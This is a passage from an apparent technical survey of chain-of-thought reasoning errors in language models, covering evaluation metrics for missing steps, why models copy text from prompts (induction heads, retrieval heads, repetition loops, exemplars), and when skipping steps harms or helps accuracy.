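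Golovneva and colleagues tested their scores with a statistic called Somers' D. For a pair of chains, one with a fault and one without, D is the probability that the sound chain scores higher minus the probability that it scores lower. A value of 1 means the sound chain always scores higher, 0 means the score does no better than chance, and 0.5 means it ranks 75% of pairs correctly if there are no ties.

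The first test used datasets of written solutions, some of which had a step deleted. The missing-step score separated the altered solutions from the intact ones almost perfectly on four datasets, with D at about 0.99 or above. On the fifth, a set of logic puzzles, D was about 0.84 with two general-purpose sentence models.

This test is much easier than it looks because the intact chains were the reference solutions. The program compared each of them with an identical text, so any deletion made the match imperfect. ROUGE, an older measure that counts only shared words and phrases, did as well or better, with D at 0.996 or above on all five datasets. The results show that the score can distinguish a shortened copy from a complete one, but they are little evidence of whether it can distinguish a model's incomplete solution from a complete solution in different words.

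Artificial deletions also differ from the missing-step errors that matter most. If someone deletes an early step from a correct solution, the later steps still use its result and the answer is still right, whereas PaLM 62B got the wrong total when it left out the grocery tip. A deleted step is therefore more like a harmless omission, such as the missing conversion from cents to dollars.

Most of ROSCOE's scores work without a reference, so they can be used on new problems, but they were poor at detecting deleted steps. The best score overall, which compares the whole chain with the whole prompt, detected ten of the twelve kinds of artificial fault, and deleted steps were one of the two it missed. Its D for deletions was 0.44 on one dataset, about 0.2 on competition mathematics and close to zero on algebra problems.

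Golovneva and colleagues also compared the reference-free scores with the experts' labels. For missing steps on GSM8K, the highest D was 0.35, which corresponds to ordering about 68% of pairs correctly. It came from a score designed to detect repetition by checking whether a step paraphrases an earlier one. Chains with more repetition were more likely to lack a step, which fits the idea that repetition takes the place of progress. But the score can't serve as a general detector of missing steps, because the relationship reversed on ESNLI, where the model explains whether one sentence follows from another. The score's D there was −0.50, so chains with less repetition were more likely to lack a step, perhaps because a very short explanation has little room for either repetition or all the necessary steps.

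Even when a score works well within one dataset, its cut-off between sound and faulty chains doesn't carry over to others. In an example from Golovneva and colleagues, a cut-off that detects repeated steps in one dataset would mark nearly every chain in another as faulty. Anyone using these scores would first need labelled examples from their own task to set the cut-off.

### Why these scores can't flag copying

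Several ROSCOE scores measure how closely a chain matches its source, meaning the prompt. The simplest, called Faithfulness-Step, averages the alignment of the chain's N steps with the source s:

Faithfulness-Step = (1/N) Σ_i align(h_i → s)

A sentence copied word for word from the prompt has a cosine of 1 with the original, so its alignment is 1, the maximum. Suppose a chain has two copied sentences followed by two new inferences, each with a best cosine of 0.6. The alignments are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8, and the score is 0.9. If the model leaves out both inferences and only copies, the score rises to the maximum of 1, even though the chain skips all the reasoning.

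The related scores Info-Step and Info-Chain also equal 1 when the chain simply repeats the whole prompt. Info-Step averages the alignment from chain to source and from source to chain, while Info-Chain turns each text into a single vector and compares the two. This result follows from the formulas, so a better sentence model wouldn't change it.

The scores suit their intended purpose of finding chains that misread the problem, are irrelevant to it or misuse its information. Invented facts tend not to resemble the prompt, so they tend to score low. But a useful inference can also score low, because it is new too. ROSCOE's Redundancy score could catch some copying. It flags steps unlike anything in the reference solution, which would include a copied sentence of filler. However, it needs a reference solution and would treat an irrelevant sentence the same way whether the model copied it or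 made it up.

Faithfulness-Step measures how similar a chain's steps are in meaning to the source text. On GSM8K, it had almost no relation to the experts' missing-step labels (D = 0.03). On ESNLI, chains that resembled the source more were less likely to lack a step (D = 0.40). Neither result supports the idea that chains closer to the prompt generally do less inference, although similarity of meaning is a much looser measure than the n-gram overlap used in studies of copying.

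### Parsing the chain as a proof

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) uses problems so simple that a program can check every sentence of a model's reasoning. Its dataset, PrOntoQA, consists of short logic puzzles. A program creates a set of categories, writes the relations between them as plain sentences, and asks whether a statement is true. In one puzzle, each cat is a carnivore, every carnivore is not herbivorous, and Fae is a cat. The question is whether Fae is not herbivorous.

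The reference chain has five sentences. The first two repeat that Fae is a cat and that cats are carnivores, and the third concludes that Fae is a carnivore. The fourth repeats the rule that carnivores are not herbivorous, and the fifth applies it to Fae. Because the wording follows a small fixed grammar, the program can translate a model's chain back into logic and test whether each sentence follows from what came before. It classifies the steps as follows.

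| What the chain says after "Fae is a cat" | Classification |
|---|---|
| "Cats are carnivores. Fae is a carnivore." | valid and atomic |
| "Fae is a carnivore." | valid but non-atomic |
| "Every cat is not herbivorous." | valid only with an extra rule of logic |
| "Cats are carnivores. Fae is a carnivore. Fae is a mammal." | ends in a valid but misleading, non-atomic step |
| "Cats are carnivores. Fae is a carnivore. Every carnivore is a cat." | ends in an invalid step |

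An atomic step takes exactly one application of a rule, while a non-atomic step takes more than one and so skips at least one intermediate step. In the fourth row, the chain jumps to "Fae is a mammal" without stating that carnivores are mammals. The step is misleading because it is true but doesn't help show that Fae is not herbivorous.

The second row is missing "Cats are carnivores", a fact from the prompt. The reference chain restates each fact before using it, and each restatement counts as a step, so a model can skip a step in PrOntoQA by failing to copy a fact from the prompt. Three of the five sentences in the reference chain restate the prompt, and a chain without them would be non-atomic even if it contained every new conclusion.

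Saparov and He call a proof correct if an unbroken path of steps leads from the given facts to the conclusion. Strict proof accuracy requires every step on this path to be valid, atomic and useful. "Skip" proof accuracy also accepts non-atomic steps. If a chain fails the strict test but passes the skip test, skipping was the only thing wrong with its path. Their most lenient measure, valid proof accuracy, also allows steps that need the extra rule of logic.

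They tested several versions of GPT-3, mainly text-davinci-002, on 48 combinations of settings with up to 400 puzzles each. Each puzzle took one, three or five deductions. Some puzzles used real categories, such as cats, and others used invented ones, such as "wumpus", so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. Each prompt contained eight worked examples, none of which skipped a step.

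In the hardest puzzles with invented categories, 2.4% of the model's steps were non-atomic. A reference chain for five deductions has 11 sentences, so if skips were spread evenly and independently, about 23% of chains of that length would contain at least one. Skips probably cluster in certain chains, which would lower this figure. The percentages are slightly uncertain because the published shares of strictly valid, broadly valid and invalid steps add up to 101.5%. The share of steps that need the extra rule is also 2.4%, and all such steps count as non-atomic, so they could make up most of the skips.

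Most of the proofs that skipped steps seem to have been otherwise sound. Across the 48 experiments, strict proof accuracy correlated poorly with how often the model answered correctly, while "skip" and valid proof accuracy correlated better, as one would expect if many chains that failed the strict test reached the right answer through a good argument with missing steps. Saparov and He note that people also skip steps when explaining their reasoning. With real categories, the model did much better and lost no accuracy between three and five deductions, which they attribute to background knowledge that let it skip some of the deductions.

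When a proof by text-davinci-002 failed, the first departure from the reference proof was usually a valid, atomic but misleading step. In one puzzle, the task is to decide whether Alex is hot. The chain correctly works out that Alex is a dumpus, and the prompt states that every dumpus is not hot. Instead of using that fact, the chain restates another from the prompt, "Dumpuses are vumpuses", and continues through further categories until it concludes that Alex is feisty and answers "True". It skips no steps before the misleading one. In smaller models, the first error was more likely to be an invalid or non-atomic step.

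The method's precision depends on the artificial language. The program treats any sentence it can't parse as incorrect, and the puzzles use a single kind of deduction. Arithmetic word problems need a much larger set of rules and far more flexible wording. These results, like all the hand-labelled counts above, come from models from 2022 or earlier, none of which had been trained to write long reasoning traces.

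### What counts as one step

PrOntoQA defines the size of a step. In other work, step size depends on how the text is divided and on who reads it. For example, Golovneva and colleagues split chains at full stops for their annotators, so joining two sentences with "and" turns two steps into one without changing the reasoning.

Reference solutions skip steps too. In one competition problem in the ROSCOE data, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose. According to the solution, he can take two yellow marbles (1 result) or two of different colours (6 results), for a total of 7. The solution gives the 6 as "4 choose 2", without explaining that there are four colours or how to calculate the number. A student preparing for the competition wouldn't need either step, but a ten-year-old would. If this solution is the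 reference, a model that also leaves out both steps gets full marks for completeness, and one that includes them has extra steps that match nothing in the reference.

An easier problem from Wei and colleagues' exemplars also shows that the number of skipped steps depends on the standard used. A room has 9 computers, and people add 5 more on each of 4 days. The ordinary exemplar restates both facts and then calculates 5 × 4 = 20 and 9 + 20 = 29. A shorter version keeps only the two calculations. It skips two steps by PrOntoQA's standard but none by the standard used for the LaMDA errors, because it is correct without any additions.

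When all the exemplars were in the shorter style, LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 14.3% to 11.1%, but it rose by one or two percentage points on three easier sets of word problems.

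## Why do language models copy from the prompt?

When exemplars restate a question's facts before calculating, as in the computer-room problem, a model may restate a new question to follow their example. But models also copy from prompts without exemplars, so researchers have looked for other causes. One is a type of component inside the model that continues any passage that has started to repeat. Text also becomes more probable each time it is repeated, and in a long prompt a model may fail to separate the relevant sentences from the rest. More than one of these explanations can be true, since a component that reproduces a sentence token by token, for example, doesn't determine which sentence the model starts copying. Most of the evidence comes from short answers, open-ended text and artificial puzzles rather than chains of thought.

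### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. At every token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings in information mainly from those with the highest weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a kind of head that continues repeated text.

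An induction head works together with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "Stephen's groceries cost $40. Stephen's", with each word as one token. The earlier head has already recorded at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "groceries" holds a record of "Stephen's". At the second "Stephen's", the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the logit of "groceries". If the model then writes "groceries", the same process raises the logit of "cost", and then of "$40". The two heads can reproduce a whole sentence in this way.

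The rule doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, and Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens. Induction heads could explain the false opening in the grocery problem. Once PaLM 62B had written "The final price", an induction head would have made "of", "Stephen's" and "groceries" more likely to follow, whether or not the sentence was true. This is a guess, because Wei and colleagues examined only the model's text.

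Olsson and colleagues give a small example of this kind of error. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". After a model had formed induction heads, it became worse at predicting "Potter" there because it put more probability on "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers during training. Induction heads appeared abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, and over the same period the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models, which can't combine two heads to form an induction head, never improved like this. When the researchers changed the attention mechanism so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models improved too. Removing the induction heads from small models made them much worse at using earlier text. The researchers did no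 such tests on their largest models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational.

Later studies removed induction heads from larger models. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B ten examples, then had it classify strings of letters by whether they followed a pattern, as XHXH does. Removing one induction head, out of 1,024 heads in total, made little difference, but removing three or more cut recall on the patterned strings by about 75–77%. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above it. These tasks test whether a model can use a repeated pattern, not how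 much it copies when it could write something else.

Models can also copy the meaning of a text without copying its exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. When they disabled 32 token induction heads in Llama 2 7B and prompted it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and the phrase "not without pleasure" disappeared. If the same thing happened in a chain of thought, the overlap rate would fall even though the model was still restating its prompt.

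The best evidence from chains of thought concerns retrieval heads, described in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). Wu, Wang and colleagues found these attention heads by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking the model to repeat it. A head scores highly if the token it attends to most is often the one the model writes next. Only about 3–6% of heads in the models they tested passed their threshold. When they disabled these heads in Mistral 7B, accuracy on GSM8K and two other benchmarks fell significantly if the model wrote a chain of thought but hardly changed if it answered directly. In typical errors, the model missed important information in the question and made something up.

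Some of that contrast may come from GSM8K, because small models solve few of its problems without a chain of thought and so have little accuracy to lose. Still, the result suggests that chains of thought depend on heads that copy. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) similarly reports that disabling retrieval heads in a model that processes both images and text harmed reasoning far more than disabling random heads. Neither experiment tested whether overactive heads cause harmful copying.

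### Self-reinforcing repetition

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability of its tokens. For instance, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They tested a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text, using 3,000 sentences, a third of them made of random tokens. After a single earlier occurrence, more than 90% of the tokens became more probable, even in the random sentences. Further repetitions raised the average probability until it levelled off. The probability rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with.

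This matters for prompt copying because every sentence in the question has already appeared once when the chain begins. If the model copies one, a third occurrence becomes even more likely. However, the effect alone doesn't guarantee copying under greedy decoding, because a token can become more probable without becoming the most probable. The experiment also used open-ended text and repeated each sentence back to back, whereas a prompt may be thousands of tokens before the text the model is writing.

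The source of this tendency is less clear. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and repetition in the output. Models repeated themselves less when training blocked some of their attention to repeated text. But in the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. Names and set phrases recur far more often, and a model may learn from them that when text starts to match an earlier passage, it usually continues the same way.

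Even a rare pattern in the training data may also be enough to make a model repeat itself. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained a small transformer to find paths through an artificial network and made 0.1% of its training examples endless loops. Once the model started looping, its probability of continuing to loop rose towards 1. When it was trained without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

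Pipis and colleagues also explain why a model might start repeating itself. Suppose that at some point in the training text the writer restates a known fact with probability p and otherwise takes the correct next step. Restating is easy to learn. If the model can't tell the correct step from n − 1 other plausible ones, training leads it to spread the remaining probability evenly:

P(restate) = p and P(correct step) = (1 − p) / n

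With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the correct step has a probability of only 0.14, compared with 0.3 for restating the fact, so greedy decoding restates it even though the training text went on to a new step 70% of the time. In the artificial network, a model trained on five possible paths kept returning to the start and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, whereas guessing would have reached it in 20%.

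Real reasoning traces show signs of the same process. With greedy decoding on competition problems, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the harder problems and 13% of the easier ones. When Pipis and colleagues had its larger teacher model continue one trace from just before the final loop, the teacher made progress. These loops repeat the model's own text, but copying a sentence from the question is also an easy alternative to a hard step. If the explanation extends to prompts, copying should increase where the next inference is difficult, which would help explain why copying is associated with wrong answers.

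Loops and prompt copying may work differently. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models attend mostly to the first tokens and the most recent ones. Once repeated text fills the recent part, attention to it rises abnormally and the model has trouble leaving the loop. This would strengthen copying from the reasoning trace, but it would draw attention away from the middle of a long prompt.

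Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, argue that even identical repetitions can have different mechanisms. They gave Pythia 1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences. With greedy decoding, 82% of the continuations eventually repeated a passage. Mahaut and Franzon then prompted the model with only the repeated passage, twice in a row, and got the same output.

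The model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the beginning after the ordinary prompts, but after the doubled prompts the probability started low and rose sharply around the second repetition. Two attention heads contributed in both cases, while others were active mainly in one. Mahaut and Franzon also tried top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p. When the text already contained several repetitions, the model kept repeating the same passage after the doubled prompts, even at high p. It also kept repeating after the ordinary prompts, but the repeated passage varied more.

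The study's design explains part of the difference in confidence. Greedy decoding had chosen the repeated passages as continuations of the ordinary prompts, so their tokens were bound to be probable after those prompts. The design is less able to explain the differences in heads and sampling, although the study only measured the heads' contributions and did not disable any. None of the text in the study was a chain of thought.

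### Copying from exemplars

Models can copy answers from exemplars as well as wording. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, call a prediction a copying error if it is wrong and matches an exemplar's answer. In one vowel-counting task, the prompt pairs New York with 2 and Lyon with 1, then gives Florida. The correct answer is 3, so an answer of 1 or 2 is a copying error. Some of these errors would occur by chance because there are so few possible numbers. But on tasks with many more possible answers, such as forming plurals, most errors by three small models were also copying errors.

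Ali and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for copying by using vowel-counting prompts that had caused copying errors. They scaled each neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up its effect on the difference in probability between the correct answer and the exemplars' answers. They then permanently set the highest-scoring neurons in one layer to zero, up to 10% of that layer's neurons, and tested the model on other tasks.

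| Model and task | Exemplars | Original accuracy | Selected neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, antonyms | 2 | 10% | 29% | 12% |
| OPT-350M, capital letters | 1 | 24% | 51% | 23% |
| Bloom-560M, antonyms | 2 | 68% | 68% | 67% |

The gains on tasks that were not used to choose the neurons suggest that some of the copying has a common cause. However, all three models have fewer than a billion parameters, and their answers are single words or letters with no reasoning before them.

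Several studies show chains of thought imitating exemplars. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that exemplars made models use more of the words that structure an argument, even when the exemplars came from a different task. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022) retrieved questions similar to the target question and used a model's own solutions to them as exemplars, though these were sometimes wrong. In one case, the exemplar questions were about how long it would take to cook "the rest" of some food, but the solutions gave the time for all of it. The model made the same mistake on the target question, but not when the exemplars were chosen at random.

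*Text and Patterns* (2022) put deliberate mistakes into exemplars about whether an activity belongs to a player's sport. Accuracy fell to just under 50%, compared with 72.1% when the model answered directly. The paper suggests that the model may be actively producing wrong answers, but guessing would give about the same score on a yes-or-no task. The model's reasoning chains are better evidence because they kept the exemplars' sentence structure while getting facts wrong.

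Good exemplars can also reduce the accuracy of reasoning models, so faulty exemplars are not the whole problem. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), Wang, Liang and colleagues gave five smaller models high-quality traces from DeepSeek-R1 on closely related problems as exemplars. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, one exemplar reduced accuracy by roughly 6–16% and three by up to 35%. *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (2024) provides some evidence that good exemplars are safe, since its method of revising exemplars worked better when they resembled the target question.

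Wang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to near-verbatim copying of the exemplars' steps, but support this with individual cases instead of counts. In one unconvincing case, the exemplar splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18, and the target question is about eight-digit multiples of 22 that use the same digits. The model's trace includes the conclusion that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each add up to 18, which Wang and colleagues treat as a mistaken copy.

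The conclusion is correct, however. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. All eight digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. Both sums must therefore be 18, and if the answer was wrong, the error was somewhere else. Accuracy did fall, but very long exemplars could also distract a model without any copying. Unrelated traces of the same length would be a useful comparison.

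### Failure to select

Fang and colleagues attribute harmful copying in long prompts to a failure to separate key evidence from distractor text. They base this mainly on the finding that correct traces had higher grounding ratios. This is the only one of these explanations drawn from prompt copying in reasoning traces.

Studies of attention heads suggest how such a failure might look inside a model. When Mistral and the other models that Wu and colleagues tested gave the wrong sentence from a long text, the retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong place, so the failure was in selecting text rather than copying it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that scoring heads by literal copying can miss those that pick out relevant text by meaning, so selection and copying may depend partly on different heads. However, Wu and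 colleagues saw these errors in simple retrieval, whereas in GSM-Infinite a model may have to copy some distractor text before it can rule it out.

Fang and colleagues' training experiments give mixed support to the idea that poor selection causes copying. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on Ruler, a long-text retrieval benchmark, from 81.4 to 93.1, but its 3-gram overlap hardly changed, from 36.9% to 35.7%. Adding a reward for overlap with key evidence raised overlap to 36.6%. Overlap dropped to 27.0% only when training also penalized overlap with distractor text. Because that penalty directly discourages copying, the drop doesn't establish that poor selection was the original cause.

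### Telling the causes apart

The explanations make different predictions about what a model copies and what would stop it.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Once a few tokens match, copying continues regardless of relevance | Disable the heads and check for paraphrase as well as exact matches |
| Self-reinforcement | Passages already copied come back with rising probability | Delete the earlier copies from the trace and let the model continue |
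| Exemplars | Copied steps and wording match an exemplar | Reword the exemplars and leave the question unchanged |
| Failure to select | The model copies key evidence and distractor text at similar rates | Mark the relevant sentences in the prompt |

Existing results are evidence against copying being purely automatic. The models that Eisenstadt and colleagues tested often departed from a matching passage, and a rule that ignores meaning can't by itself explain why the models copied selectively in correct traces.

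Most interventions inside models have targeted repetition loops. Doan and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were more active in the 30 tokens after a repetition began than in the 30 before. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers reduced repetitive output and only slightly reduced the model's ability to recognize patterns in its prompt. Switching off such neurons in the final layers cut recall on patterned strings by up to 60%. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) found that activating internal features linked to repetition caused more repetition on harder questions than on easier ones. This fits the idea that models repeat text when the next step is difficult.

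Both studies selected components using cases where the model repeated its own output, so they may have missed components that copy from the prompt. A more direct test would be to disable token induction heads while a model solves GSM-Infinite problems. If the model's output then overlapped less with the distractor text and accuracy rose, the heads would be a cause of harmful copying. If accuracy fell, as it did when Wu and colleagues disabled retrieval heads, the model probably needed the token induction heads to find the facts for its next step.

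## Why do language models skip steps, and when is skipping harmless?

A model that fails to copy a fact from its prompt can't write the steps that depend on it. But models also skip steps when they have all the facts. In artificial word problems, they often begin to calculate a quantity before they have the numbers it depends on. They also learn from written solutions that leave steps out. Some skips are harmless because a model can do a short calculation internally and write only the result. Whether this works depends on how much calculation the missing step requires and how well the model can do it in one go.

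### Starting a calculation too early

The most controlled evidence comes from program-generated problems. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on iGSM, a dataset that imitates GSM8K but requires no common sense or difficult arithmetic. Each calculation combines two numbers modulo 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7. The remaining difficulty is to work out each quantity after the ones it depends on.

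In one problem, the number of film studios at Central High equals the number of daypacks in a dance studio plus the number of messenger backpacks in a film studio. Each sentence of a solution names a quantity ("Define Central High's Film Studio as") and then calculates it. A solution can calculate the number of film studios only if it has already found the other two numbers.

The most common error is naming a quantity before its inputs are known, which Ye and colleagues describe as skipping steps. GPT-4 and GPT-4o make the same error on these problems. Once a model has written the name, it can't delete it, and the solution goes wrong from there.

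The model's internal state often shows the error straight away. Ye and colleagues trained a small classifier to read this state just after the model wrote a quantity's name and predict whether that quantity was ready to calculate. The classifier was right about 99% of the time across all quantities, and it caught about 60% of the cases where the model had just made its first error. Their explanation is that the model must choose among many quantities before it writes a name, but afterwards its attention can concentrate on the inputs of one.

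They then used the classifier during decoding. Whenever the classifier detected an error, the model went back to the end of the previous sentence and sampled again, up to ten times per solution. They also tried training on "retry data", in which some solution steps start with a quantity that isn't ready, then give a marker that means "go back", then a correct step. The results below are for problems with 23 operations, from models trained on problems with at most 15.

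| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training on error-free solutions | 78% |
| The same model, sampling again after a detected error | 80% |
| Training from scratch on retry data, 20% error rate | 92% |
| Training from scratch on retry data, 50% error rate | 94% |
| Error-free training, then light fine-tuning on retry data | 63–79% |
| Training from scratch with fake errors, 20% rate | 91% |
| Training from scratch with fake errors, 50% rate | 61% |

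Accuracy rose two points from 78%, which still beat beam search, a method that follows several candidate continuations in parallel. If detecting an error were enough to fix it, a 60% detection rate would have raised accuracy to about 91%. A perfect detector did much better than the actual one, so missed errors and false alarms probably explain a good part of the shortfall.

Retry data worked far better, even though the models trained on the same number of tokens and therefore saw fewer problems. The models didn't learn to make more errors. With a 20% error rate in training, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Light fine-tuning, which changes only a small set of added parameters, helped little or not at all. Updating the whole model worked, but it took as much compute as training from scratch.

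The fake errors are the most relevant to skipped steps. A program makes one by taking a quantity from later in the same solution and inserting it too early, which requires no understanding of the problem. Training on these errors teaches the model not to jump ahead. Ye and colleagues report that this significantly improves accuracy, but it does so only at moderate rates. Some of the inserted quantities could have correctly come next, so at a 50% rate the model probably learns to reject too many correct steps.

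Premature naming doesn't explain why a model stops one step too soon, as PaLM 62B did when it left out the grocery tip.

### Gaps in training solutions

People who write solutions often leave out whatever they find obvious. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls such an omission a thought leap. Its definition uses a function V, which is true for two neighbouring steps if the move from one to the next is sound and sufficiently detailed. A solution that reaches its answer contains a thought leap wherever

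V(s_k, s_{k+1}) = False

for neighbouring steps s_k and s_{k+1}. To repair the leap, someone has to insert steps until V is true for every neighbouring pair. The definition doesn't say how to calculate V, so it leaves open what counts as one step.

In one example, the problem is to find how many throws of two eight-sided dice guarantee a repeated total. The solution gives the range of totals as 2 to 16, then adds 15 and 1 to get 16 throws. It skips the step of counting the 15 possible totals, and a reader might wonder why there aren't 14.

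To train a model to fill such gaps, the researchers took solutions with at least six steps from an existing dataset and treated them as complete. They deleted one or two steps from solutions of up to ten steps, and one to three from longer ones. They always kept the last step and left about a fifth of the solutions intact so that the model would also learn to recognize complete solutions. This gave 588,000 training examples.

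The resulting 7-billion-parameter model, CoT-Bridge, marks where steps are missing and writes them. On held-out examples, 78% of the gaps it marked were real, and it found 78% of all the gaps. A general model ten times larger scored 34% on both measures. However, the same deletion procedure created the training and test gaps, and the gaps that experts leave may be harder to find.

The researchers then used CoT-Bridge to repair two large collections of maths solutions and trained other models on the repaired solutions. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose by between 1.4 and 5.9 percentage points compared with training on the original solutions. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, from 43.9% to 49.7%.

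Part of this improvement may come from adding text by a capable maths model, wherever it goes. With one collection, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points from the repaired solutions and 1.8 points when a variant of CoT-Bridge added steps at random positions. With the other, the gains were 3.4 and 0.6 points. Filling gaps therefore seems to matter, but it doesn't account for the whole improvement.

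*Mind the Gap* also tests the reverse by deleting steps from training solutions. It trains Llama 3.1 8B on each version for 200 updates and evaluates the model on GSM8K after every ten updates.

| Steps deleted per solution | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 62.8% |
| 2 | 61.8% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 48.4% | 39.8% |
| All except the last | 17.7% | 13.7% |

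This is good evidence that gaps in training solutions can lower accuracy. The harm from ordinary expert solutions is probably smaller, because the experiment deleted steps at random, while experts mostly omit easy ones. The experiment also measured only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the models themselves skipped more steps.

### Training models to skip steps

In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models to write shorter solutions for three simple tasks: rearranging equations written in unfamiliar symbols, adding numbers digit by digit, and tracking which way someone faces after a series of turns.

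Liu and colleagues first trained models to solve each problem in a stated number of steps. They then asked the models to solve the training problems in one or two fewer steps, kept the correct solutions, and added them to the full ones. They trained a model on this mixture and repeated the process five times. For the final tests, they trained models on the mixture without instructions about length. The results for Llama 2 7B, compared with training on full solutions only, were as follows.

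| Task | Average steps | Accuracy on familiar lengths | Accuracy on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 3.2 → 2.4 | 99.9% → 99.8% | 7.9% → 8.1% |
| Addition | 2.9 → 1.5 | 100% → 99.2% | 0% → 4.8% |
| Directions | 7.0 → 6.5 | 100% → 100% | 42.0% → 51.8% |

The step counts are for problems of lengths seen in training. The hardest problems were much longer. In the hardest addition problems, for example, both numbers had four to seven digits, compared with at most three in training.

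Skipping steps had almost no effect on accuracy on familiar problems and sometimes improved it on longer ones. The smaller model, phi-3-mini, improved on the hardest problems in all three tasks, rising from 5.4% to 15.0% on addition. Training longer on only full solutions didn't produce these gains. But some figures are unstable. The comparison of training lengths gives 14.3% for the hardest equations after the fifth round, while the main results give 8.1%, averaged over three runs.

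A model can write a short solution without being able to do the calculation behind it. In the early rounds, when Liu and colleagues asked for equation solutions with one step fewer, the model's solutions were nearly always the requested length, but only 8% of its answers were correct. With two steps fewer, 3% were correct. Models trained only on full solutions also skipped steps without being asked when a problem was longer than those in training, and this lowered their accuracy.

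The results are compatible with *Mind the Gap*. Its deletion experiment removed steps whether or not the model could manage without them. Liu and colleagues kept a shortened solution only if the model had reached the right answer that way, and they also kept the full solutions in the training data. Their tasks are also so regular that combining two steps is fairly easy to learn, which may not be true of competition problems.

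### Steps a model computes without writing them

In the addition task, a model that skips steps learns to add several digits at once. It can do this because every token passes through many layers, and later layers can use what earlier layers calculated. When LaMDA wrote "60 - 1/3 = 40" in the problem about workers quitting, it may have worked out a third of 60 in some layers and subtracted it in later ones.

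A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces the next token. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit because the result becomes part of the input, so even the first layers can use it when computing later tokens. Tokens that carry no result don't provide this benefit, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that a row of dots did not help LaMDA.

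Models can also plan without writing the plan down. Ye and colleagues note that models trained on iGSM work out which quantities the answer requires before they write the first sentence. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) looked for the earliest point in each reasoning trace at which the model could give the correct answer. It found that several models could solve many problems with little or no written reasoning, even though they wrote long traces for the same problems.

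*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) turns this into a measure called redundancy, which is the largest share of a correct trace's steps that can be cut from the end while the same model still gives the right answer. If a trace of 50 steps has a redundancy of 0.8, its first 10 steps are enough. By this definition, whether a step is necessary depends on the model, and a weaker model might need some of the other 40. Steps are only cut from the end, so the measure can't show whether a model could still answer correctly without an early step.

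Shortening a chain of thought seems to be harmless up to a fairly sharp limit. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared different prompts for shorter reasoning and found that each question has a minimum number of tokens, below which the model fails. Accuracy depended mainly on the length of the chain and much less on how the prompt told the model to shorten it.

### Chain length and accuracy

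Early work on prompting suggested that longer chains were better. *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lengthened the reasoning in the prompt's worked examples by adding steps such as rereading the question, summarizing progress and checking the answer. With hand-written examples, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.7% to 70.1%. Without examples, adding "you must think more steps" to the usual instruction raised it from 64.1% to 76.1%. Shortening the reasoning in the examples lowered accuracy.

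The benefit depended on the task. On SingleEq, an easier set of problems, longer exemplars reduced accuracy from 92.1% to 89.0%. The experiment also doesn't separate length from content. Jin and colleagues attribute the gains to length because the added steps contain no new facts, but checking an answer or writing an equation is useful even when it adds no facts.

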